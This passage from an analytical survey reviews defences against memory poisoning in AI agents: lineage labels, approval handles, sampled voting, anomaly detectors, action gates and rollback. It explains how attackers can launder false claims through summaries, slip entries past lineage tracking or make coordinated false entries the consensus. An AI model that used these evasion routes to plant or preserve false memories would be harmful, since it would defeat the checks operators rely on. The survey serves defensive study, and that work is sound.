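The bracketed term equals 1 for a strong link and 0 for a weak one. Suppose the note about damage claims has two parents, the customer's message (label 0, weight 0.4) and the carrier's page (label 3, weight 0.8). Both weights exceed τ = 0.3, so both links are strong, and the note gets label 3. The harness can still retrieve the note to answer questions, but a separate check blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

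The central theorem concerns longer chains, such as a summary of a summary. If a chain starts from an entry with label 2 or 3 and every link is strong, the last entry also has label 2 or 3. The proof goes link by link: if a parent has label 2 or higher and its link is strong, the maximum for its child must be at least 2. So the untrusted origin survives any number of rewrites, provided the harness records every link and none of the weights is too low. The theorem doesn't show how often real summaries meet those conditions.

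### Choosing the threshold

To examine the condition, the paper uses an example in which the judging model becomes less confident at each step. The weight of link K is 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1):

| Link | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.441 |
| 4 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.216 |

The label reaches the end of the chain only if every link's weight is above the threshold τ. The last link has the lowest weight, so τ must be below 0.441 for a chain of three links and below 0.216 for a chain of five. A higher threshold is less cautious, because it makes the system disregard more links and therefore lose more warnings.

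*MemLineage* recommends lower thresholds, at most 0.30 for three links and at most 0.10 for five, because the values the researchers tested jump from 0.10 to 0.30 and then to 0.50. In the five-link chain, the label survived at 0.10 and disappeared at 0.30. A threshold of 0.20 would also have kept it, but the researchers didn't test it. The recommended limits are safe for this example but lower than necessary.

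A script supplied the weights, so neither set of limits applies directly to a real agent. A real judging model could give the first link a low score and the fifth a high one, and one weak link is enough to break the chain.

### What the tests measured

The paper's main test compares three defences against three attacks:

| Defence | Forged entry from an unregistered writer | False experience saved under the agent's key | Laundered summary |
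|---|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures and a Merkle log | Blocked | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Signatures, log and lineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures stopped only the first attack, because the other two entries had valid signatures. The test was scripted and used no language model. The lineage defence used the coarse method, and all 1,000 repetitions gave identical results. The table therefore shows that the rules work as designed on three prepared cases, not how often attacks would succeed against a deployed agent.

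The researchers also ran a small test with live models. In the first session, the agent summarised an untrusted vendor document into memory. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and could request a harmful action.

| Model | Harmful action without a defence (95% interval) | With MemLineage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex, 20 trials | 25% (11% to 47%) | 0% (0% to 16%) |
| gpt-5.4-mini, 10 trials | 20% (6% to 51%) | 0% (0% to 28%) |

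A third model, gpt-5.2, never requested the action, even without a defence. For the other two models, the results were in the expected direction, but the intervals overlap. Later runs on the AgentDojo benchmark mainly tested the check on actions.

### When a link is missing

If an entry has no strong parent, MemLineage labels it trusted. An attacker therefore doesn't have to forge a good label and only needs the system to miss the bad one. The paper shows three ways this could happen:

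- The agent saves a summary without naming the page it came from, and the harness hasn't recorded a retrieval just before. The entry has no parents.
- The attacker's text has a weight of 0.20 and the threshold is 0.30, while trusted texts have strong links. The label survives if the weight is 0.50.
- A chain of five rewrites ends with the weight of 0.216 from the example above, again with a threshold of 0.30.

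The harmful action went ahead in all three cases. The first case may be easier to cause than it sounds, because the harness automatically takes the results of the latest retrieval as parents. As the paper describes it, this would miss a page the agent had read earlier in the session that was still in its context.

The judging model is another weak point because it reads the attacker's text to score it. MemLineage passes that text as data in a fixed structure and tells the judge not to follow it. It also cuts each parent to 2,000 characters, so an attacker could presumably put the false claim after the cut. If the judge can't be reached, the software assigns a low weight, which under the paper's own rule can remove the link and leave the entry trusted, although the paper describes a low weight as the safe choice.

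Stricter settings closed all three gaps in scripted tests. The harness can refuse sensitive actions based on entries without parents, count every link with a positive weight as strong, or lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email. The operator could avoid this by asking the user to reconfirm such actions.

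### How much of the lineage is enough?

Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that blocking leaks required recording 75–90% of lineage. The study behind it concerned a different problem, so the finding doesn't show that a memory system can tolerate a few missing links.

Sangaraju and Vissa (2026), in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, simulated company departments whose agents share saved results. For example, Finance uses customers' incomes to compute a list of high-value customers. Marketing isn't allowed to see incomes, but it could retrieve the list, which doesn't include them. The proposed system records every database column used to produce a result and returns the result only to departments allowed to see all the sensitive columns used. The system is meant to keep data confidential, whereas a defence against memory poisoning has to keep false data from guiding actions.

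The researchers then removed part of the record and measured how often a department received a result it shouldn't have:

| Share of columns recorded | Five-table database | Eight-table database |
|---|---|---|
| No lineage check | 18.8% | 25.5% |
| 50% | 16.3% | 10.3% |
| 75% or more | 0% | Not yet 0% |
| 90% or more | 0% | 0% |

The larger database needed a more complete record because its sensitive columns were spread over more steps. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend a record that is at least 90% complete. But their proof that nothing leaks assumes a complete record, so a 90% complete record still fails if the missing part is the income column.

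The simulation modelled gaps caused by bugs and unclear queries, but an attacker would try to remove one particular link. One missing link was enough to cause MemLineage's first failure above, so the 90% figure is a poor target for a memory under attack.

Automatic recording has gaps too. Sangaraju and Vissa use a program that reads each database query and lists its columns. It can miss columns inside a stored procedure or behind a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table. They expect such gaps to cause unnecessary refusals, because the system treats a result as sensitive when the program fails. But the system may not notice when the program overlooks a column, so the result could leak. The origins of a summary are even harder to record, because there is no query to read and nobody can list exactly which sentences influenced the model.

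### When everything becomes untrusted

The safest response to missing links is to assume that everything in the context influenced the summary. But this soon labels most new summaries untrusted, which makes the labels useless. Suppose 10% of the entries in the shop's memory are untrusted, and each new summary draws on five entries at random. Then 41% of new summaries will draw on at least one untrusted entry (1 − 0.9⁵). Once 41% of the whole store is untrusted, 93% of new summaries will.

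Zhan and colleagues tested a rule that gave every memory the lowest authority label of any source in the conversation. Agents following it acted without authority in only 5.1% of cases, but they also completed only 5.1% of the authorised tasks, compared with 53.9% when each claim had its own correct label. In *MemLineage*'s scripted tests, a rule that refused every sensitive action while untrusted text was in the prompt blocked all 13 legitimate actions.

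Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways to keep one web page from tainting a whole session. The harness could summarise trusted and untrusted text separately. At the shop, one summary would cover the customer's messages and the order database, and another the carrier's page. The model writing the trusted summary must not see the page, or the page could still influence it. Separate summaries also split up facts that belong together, such as the customer's question and the answer the agent found online.

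The harness could instead track the source of each claim, as Zhan and colleagues' labels do, or replace old tool results with placeholders. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia cite, placeholders worked as well as model-written summaries on software repair tasks and cost less. Placeholders avoid rewriting the text, but the agent has to fetch the original again if it needs the details.

FIDES, a 2025 system for controlling information flow in agents, keeps selected tool results out of the main model's context. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it labels messages, tool arguments and outputs, and hides sensitive outputs behind variables. A separate, isolated model can inspect a hidden value and answer in a restricted format. For example, it could read the carrier's page and answer only yes or no to whether the parcel has arrived. The page's author could make that answer false but couldn't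 use it to insert an email address.

*MemLineage*, which comes from a competing project, describes FIDES's labels as lasting for only one run, so a summary saved for a later run would lose them.

### Hiding untrusted memory until someone approves it

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, apply a similar idea to memory that lasts between sessions. PerMIT trusts only what the user types and the exact values that someone has approved. Filing a damage claim would work like this:

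1. The main agent asks its memory for the carrier's claims address.
2. A second model, which can search untrusted memory but can't use tools, finds the entry.
3. The harness gives the main agent an opaque handle, such as "item 7", instead of the text.
4. The agent requests an email with "item 7" as the recipient.
5. The harness shows the user the exact address, its source and the user's original instruction.
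6. If the user approves, the harness puts the address into the email.

The agent can also request a summary of untrusted entries in a fixed format, and the harness stores that summary as untrusted. PerMIT doesn't have to estimate how much the untrusted entries influenced the main agent, because the agent never reads them and so can't restate them as trusted text. Approval is a form of endorsement, like promoting a lesson from the holding area.

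Jiang and colleagues prove two properties, Action Integrity and Reasoning Integrity. Action Integrity means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool. Reasoning Integrity applies to two runs with the same starting state, user input, timing and random choices, but different untrusted content in memory. If the system also displays the same things to the user and the user makes the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves the same. Untrusted content can therefore affect the agent only through what appears on the screen.

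Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, has checked the proofs for a single user, but the files are currently available only on request. The proofs assume that the harness labels sources correctly, that nobody alters stored text, and that the display shows the real value. A link that fills in a prompt could make the first assumption false if the harness treated that prompt as typed by the user.

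The proofs hold even if the user makes bad decisions, so if the user approves the attacker's address, PerMIT counts the email as authorised. An approval also covers later uses of the same value with the same tool, whatever the task or date. An address approved for one customer's claim could therefore receive another customer's details without the user having to approve it again.

The researchers tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted memory stays dormant until a later session. The table gives the attack success rate, then a usefulness score that falls sharply if the agent fails at any of seven abilities.

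| Memory and approval method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searchable memory, no defence | 0% / 82 | 10% / 67 | 80% / 54 | 20% / 99 |
| PerMIT, approves everything | 0% / 96 | 10% / 91 | 10% / 90 | 0% / 86 |
| PerMIT, the model checks its own requests | 0% / 90 | 0% / 87 | 0% / 89 | 0% / 79 |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model (2B) checks | 0% / 80 | 0% / 77 | 0% / 67 | 0% / 73 |

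For Kimi, most of the improvement came before any check rejected anything, probably because the agent no longer read the planted text. PerMIT also searches its memory differently from the ordinary system, which may explain part of the gain in usefulness. The attack rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each figure comes from few trials. The attacks on Claude failed even without a defence, so those results can't be used to judge the defence. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could search for text that the checking model would wrongly accept.

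PerMIT reduces the work of checking values by letting users share approvals. Once enough users have approved an entry for a tool, later users can use it with that tool without checking it again. In a simulated community of 120 users, this saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%.

Shared approval depends on reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose an entry needs ten approvals and the attacker controls three accounts. A bad entry then passes only if seven honest reviewers miss the problem. If each independently has a 50% chance of missing it, the chance that all seven do is below 1%. If all seven use the same model and make the same mistakes, that chance could be as high as 50%. Risk was also higher in the paper's simulations when reviewers' errors were correlated.

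In a test with up to 90 agents building a shared store, none of 12 planted injections gained enough approvals to be accepted. But each community used one family of models to write and review entries, so a claim that fooled one reviewer might well have fooled the others.

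## What limits the harm when a false record gets through?

Suppose a customer falsely tells the shop's support agent that managers have approved refunds of up to $1,000 without a photo of the damage, and the agent believes it. The agent has permission to save memories, so it saves the claim, and the harness signs the entry. The log accurately records the write. The entry gets a trusted label because the customer typed the claim, and a tired reviewer approves it. The false entry has now passed every check on its way into memory.

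The shop can still limit the harm by not letting one entry determine an answer alone, refusing actions that depend on the entry, and undoing its effects once someone discovers it.

### Answering from random samples of memory

For false entries with valid tags, Sharma adds a second component to SMSR, which answers each question several times from different parts of memory:

1. The harness retrieves the 20 entries that best match the question.
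2. It draws 5 of them at random, and the agent answers from those alone.
3. A separate model call, the judge, labels the answer correct, malicious or neither.
4. The harness repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has five answers, drawing from all 20 entries each time.
5. It returns an answer that has the most common label.

If one of the 20 candidates is false, a draw of 5 leaves it out with probability 15/20, or 0.75, and includes it with probability 0.25. To win a majority, the attacker needs the false entry to appear in at least three of the five draws. Even if the agent believes the entry every time it appears, the probability of this is:

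10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five draws contain the entry. The attack should therefore succeed at most 10.4% of the time.

The bound rises quickly if the attacker plants more entries. With two false entries, a draw misses both with probability (15/20) × (14/19), or about 0.553, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 40%.

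| Candidates | False entries among them | Bound | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 40.2% | Not tested |
| 20 | 3 | 68.4% | Not tested |
| 11 | 1 | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| 12 | 2 | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| 13 | 3 | 94.5% | 92.7% |

Each measured rate comes from 450 trials with false policies that Sharma had planted. In the more realistic test, where the agent itself wrote and signed the false policy, attack success fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

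The bound may be too low because it assumes that the attacker needs three of the five answers to be malicious. The harness picks the most common of three labels, so two malicious answers, two correct ones and one "neither" make a tie, and the published procedure doesn't specify how to break it. In three tests with reworded false entries, attack success was slightly above the bound each time, for example 43.1% against 41.5%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but ties could also explain them.

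More candidates lower the bound. To keep it below 10%, the harness needs 21 candidates for one false entry, 39 for two and 57 for three. However, random draws limit true entries in the same way. If only one of 20 candidates contains the shop's real photo rule, that entry appears in most of the draws only 10.4% of the time, so the agent will usually fail to find the answer.

Sharma reports a smaller loss, with correct answers to ordinary questions falling from 90% to 85%. These figures come from 80 trials across four configurations, so if Sharma divided the trials evenly, the drop is one question out of 20. The loss could be much larger for facts that appear only once in memory. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one.

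### How would the judge know?

The judge is there because counting identical answers favors the false entry. Answers based on that entry repeat the same claim, while the others say "I don't know" in many different ways. In one set of 15 questions, choosing the most frequent wording let the attacker win 93.3% of the time. Counting labels on the same answers reduced this to 13.3%.

But in these tests, each question had a correct answer and an attacker's answer that Sharma had written in advance. At the shop, nobody knows what the attacker's answer will be. A judge that sees only the question and the reply can't tell whether the shop requires photos above $100 or above $1,000. If it could, the harness could reject malicious answers without a vote.

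Sharma checked the judge by having a second model label 84 answers, and the two models agreed on 97.6% of them. Their agreement is evidence that the labels were consistent, but not that either model could recognise a false policy at an unfamiliar company.

A judge could instead group answers that make the same claim, without deciding which claim is true. The vote would still limit the influence of one false entry, but "I don't know" would often win. Sharma did not test this version.

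### Detecting the false entry when the agent reads it

Lin and colleagues describe A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that retrieves related memories, works out a separate line of reasoning from each, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an attack. It saves the attacks it detects as lessons for later.

This comparison needs several entries, most of them true. The test version in *MemForm* skips the check when there is only one record, because there is nothing to compare it with. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the method also fails when an attacker adds so many consistent false entries that they become the consensus. A true correction to an outdated policy could presumably look like an anomaly too.

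Sharma also tested a similar but simpler check. The agent answers once with memory and once without, and if the answers differ, the check uses the one produced without memory. With one false entry and 20 genuine ones, the attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against this check and 8.0% against SMSR. But the model had no other knowledge of the fictional company's policies, so the check would probably reject true entries too. The comparison measured only attack success, not how much useful memory the check discarded.

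Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, look for signs of a coordinated attack in who wrote the retrieved entries and when. Their defence has three tiers:

- If the entries share writers or contexts, or arrived in a burst, a program flags them without calling a model.
- A model judges borderline groups of entries.
- Groups with no warning signs pass through.

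The system sets the judge's threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that compares new scores with those of a calibration sample. This limits the average false-positive rate to about 8.2%, as long as new harmless groups resemble the sample. Across 48 combinations of model, retrieval method and dataset, the median share of attacks detected rose from 30% to 100%, with 67.8% fewer calls to the judge.

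If 1% of retrievals contained an attack and MemShield caught every one, a false-positive rate of 8.2% would still produce about eight false alarms for each real attack. The first tier also relies on signs of coordination, so it has no burst or overlap to detect when a single customer plants one false refund rule.

A system can also rank a suspicious memory lower instead of rejecting it. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), each memory has a weight between 0 and 1, and the harness ranks memories by multiplying this weight by their similarity to the question. Between tasks, the system adds slight random noise to each memory's embedding, measures how the embedding responds, and lowers the weights of unusual memories.

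The researchers report that this cut the success of AgentPoison-style attacks by over 95%. A wrongly suspected memory can also regain its weight, which isn't possible after deletion. But the score reflects the geometry of the embeddings, not the truth of the claim, so a false refund rule written in the same style as the true ones may look normal.

### Detecting attacks from the sequence of actions

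A monitor could ignore the contents of memory and watch only the agent's tool calls. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, June 2026, substantially revised in later versions) studied attacks in which the agent retrieves a planted address and sends data to it. If the agent can get the address only through a memory tool, the log must show a retrieval before the send. The logs showed this order in all 289 successful attacks that Leong used to test the rule.

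Ordinary work produces the same sequence, for example when an agent looks up a customer's address and then emails the customer. Across 13 models, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless runs. If 1% of runs were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real, or at least about 25 false alarms for each real one.

A rule that checked the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses, and requiring both warning signs still flagged 45%. Leong has withdrawn the claim that the sequence works as a detector. If the harness inserts memories into the prompt without a tool call, as Hermes does, the log won't show the sequence unless the harness also records those retrievals.

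### Refusing the action

The shop may be able to prevent harm without recognising the false entry. *MemLineage* describes a gate that checks sensitive tool calls, such as payments and emails, before they run. The gate finds the memories mentioned in a call's arguments and looks up their integrity labels. Summaries inherit these labels from their sources. The gate also applies rules about which sources may set each argument.

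For a payment's recipient, the rule could accept a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not an item from an external to-do list. The to-do item can stay in the prompt, but it can't determine who receives the money. The gate returns one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the harness does | Example for a supplier's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the call | The account number comes from the trusted bill |
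| Deny | Refuses the call and tells the agent why | The account number comes only from a web page |
| Require-User | Waits for the user's decision | The user decides whether to pay that account |
| Strip-and-Retry | Removes the untrusted text and asks the agent to try again | The agent reads the bill again without the web page |
| Repair-and-Retry | Replaces the unauthorised value with an authorised one and retries the call | The account number on the bill replaces the attacker's |

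The researchers tested the gate on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, using gpt-5.3-codex. In a second test, they deliberately made the agent vulnerable by having it trust instructions in tool results.

| Configuration | Standard agent: attacks succeeded | Standard agent: tasks completed | Vulnerable agent: attacks succeeded | Vulnerable agent: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
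| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair-and-Retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Six pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, because zero successes in six would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 46% even if the pairs were independent. The verdicts still differed in practice. With the vulnerable agent, Strip-and-Retry blocked 31 calls across the six pairs, while Repair-and-Retry blocked four and repaired four.

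The repairs also relied on unusually good information, because the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own answers. A real system would need an authenticated source, such as invoices from a bank's software interface. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, so these runs tested the gate only on tool results.

The false refund rule would pass the label check, since the harness marked the customer's claim as trusted. The shop could still stop the refund with a rule about sources that requires every refund above $100 to have an approval in the shop's own approval system, whatever the agent's memory contains. That rule would not stop the agent from giving a customer false advice, because a reply to the customer may not count as a sensitive action.

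### Giving the agent fewer permissions

An agent that can only read logs can't run a command that an attacker has planted in one. This applies the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. In LogJack, telling models not to execute fixes worked for most of the eight models but not for Llama. Removing the tools for running commands would have stopped all eight from running planted commands.

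Agents that do need to act can be limited in the arguments they pass to tools. Shah and Kathrotia describe Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against fixed rules. A model can draft and update these rules, but any change that expands the agent's permissions needs approval. If the shop's Progent rules capped refunds at $100, the false rule about $1,000 could cost the shop at most $100 per refund.

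The operator could also have one agent read the logs and choose a repair from a fixed list, and have a separate program that never sees the logs carry it out. An attacker's text in the logs might still cause an unnecessary restart, but it couldn't add a new command to the list.

Read-only access leaves some risks. The agent can put a false diagnosis in its report, and an engineer may then run a harmful repair by hand. Even a tool that only fetches web pages can leak data, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests.

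### Tracing and removing what came from the entry

If the shop discovers the false refund rule after three weeks, deleting that entry may not be enough, because the agent could have written new entries after following it. *MemoryDojo* therefore tracks persistence, when the agent retrieves the original false entry, separately from propagation, when that entry's influence spreads to new ones.

With a record of lineage, recovery could work like this:

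1. An investigator starts from a harmful action and identifies the entry behind it, for example by removing suspect memories and checking whether the agent's answer changes.
2. The harness quarantines the entry, so that the agent can't retrieve it but investigators can still read it.
3. The harness follows the lineage links forward and quarantines every summary, lesson and skill that descends from the entry.
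4. A reviewer restores the descendants that have independent support, or the operator returns the whole memory to an earlier state.
5. The harness clears any cached computations and re-runs the tasks that depended on the removed entries.

*MemAudit* (2026) automates the first step without needing anyone to label false entries beforehand. It estimates how much each memory contributed to the harmful behaviour, looks for structurally unusual entries, and ranks the suspects for removal. For the third step, Lin and colleagues describe Zep Agent Skills, which links each field of a skill to the runs that support it. Deleting one of those runs withdraws the skill from search until someone repairs it.

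Overly broad lineage links are less of a problem in recovery than in everyday use. If they lead the harness to quarantine a harmless entry, a reviewer can restore it, but a missing link can leave the false claim in use.

For the fourth step, *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. To roll back, users can describe the state they want in ordinary language, and the system searches short descriptions of past versions to find it. After the rollback, the agent's memory searches return only entries from the restored version.

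A rollback also discards everything useful the agent has learned since the snapshot. Suppose the shop's agent has saved 400 entries since the false rule, and 12 of them descend from it. Restoring the last snapshot before the rule would lose 388 good entries. Removing only the entries with a recorded link to the rule would keep those, but would miss any descendant whose link wasn't recorded. The shop could also restore the snapshot and add back the entries that pass a new check, which would take longer.

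### How well recovery works

If the operator knows which entry is false, removing it usually corrects the agent's answers. In the *MemPoison* benchmark, deleting the planted entry and searching memory again turned over 90% of the poisoned answers into clean ones. This held at all three levels of difficulty, including attacks spread over several sessions. Finding the false entry is probably harder than removing it.

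Removing false content without damaging the rest is also difficult. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 310 attack cases on 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model. In the cases where poisoning succeeded, 86.3% of repairs passed the check for removing the malicious content, but only 62.5% passed the check for preserving harmless memories.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports results from PurgeBench, a benchmark by the same developers. It plants 30 false entries, applies a recovery method and scores the result:

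score = harmonic mean(E, U) × R

E measures how much of the poison the method removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well the memory resists the poison's return. The score is the harmonic mean of E and U, multiplied by R. If E is 0.9 and U is 0.8, their harmonic mean is about 0.85, and an R of 0.9 gives a score of 0.76. The score is zero if the method does nothing, which makes E zero, or wipes the memory, which makes U zero.

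The content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored only 0.036. They look for injection phrases and leaked secrets, but the planted entries included plausible false facts. Recovery based on each entry's recorded provenance worked best of the methods tested. The developers built both the format and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

### What nobody can undo

ChronoMem restores the agent's memory but doesn't reverse the effects of the agent's actions elsewhere, which Su and colleagues leave to each application to handle. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't take back customer details that the agent has emailed to an attacker. Shah and Kathrotia make the same point about forms submitted on live websites. Other agents may have copied the false claim into memories that the shop doesn't control.

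If the affected runs were used as training data, the shop would have to go back to a version of the model from before that training and retrain it without those runs.

Delaying actions that can't be reversed gives the shop a chance to stop them. Shah and Kathrotia cite Cordon, a system that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding outside actions in a buffer until they had passed a check. The shop could hold every large refund for an hour, but that would prevent a mistaken payment only if someone noticed the problem in time, and the false rule in this example went unnoticed for three weeks.
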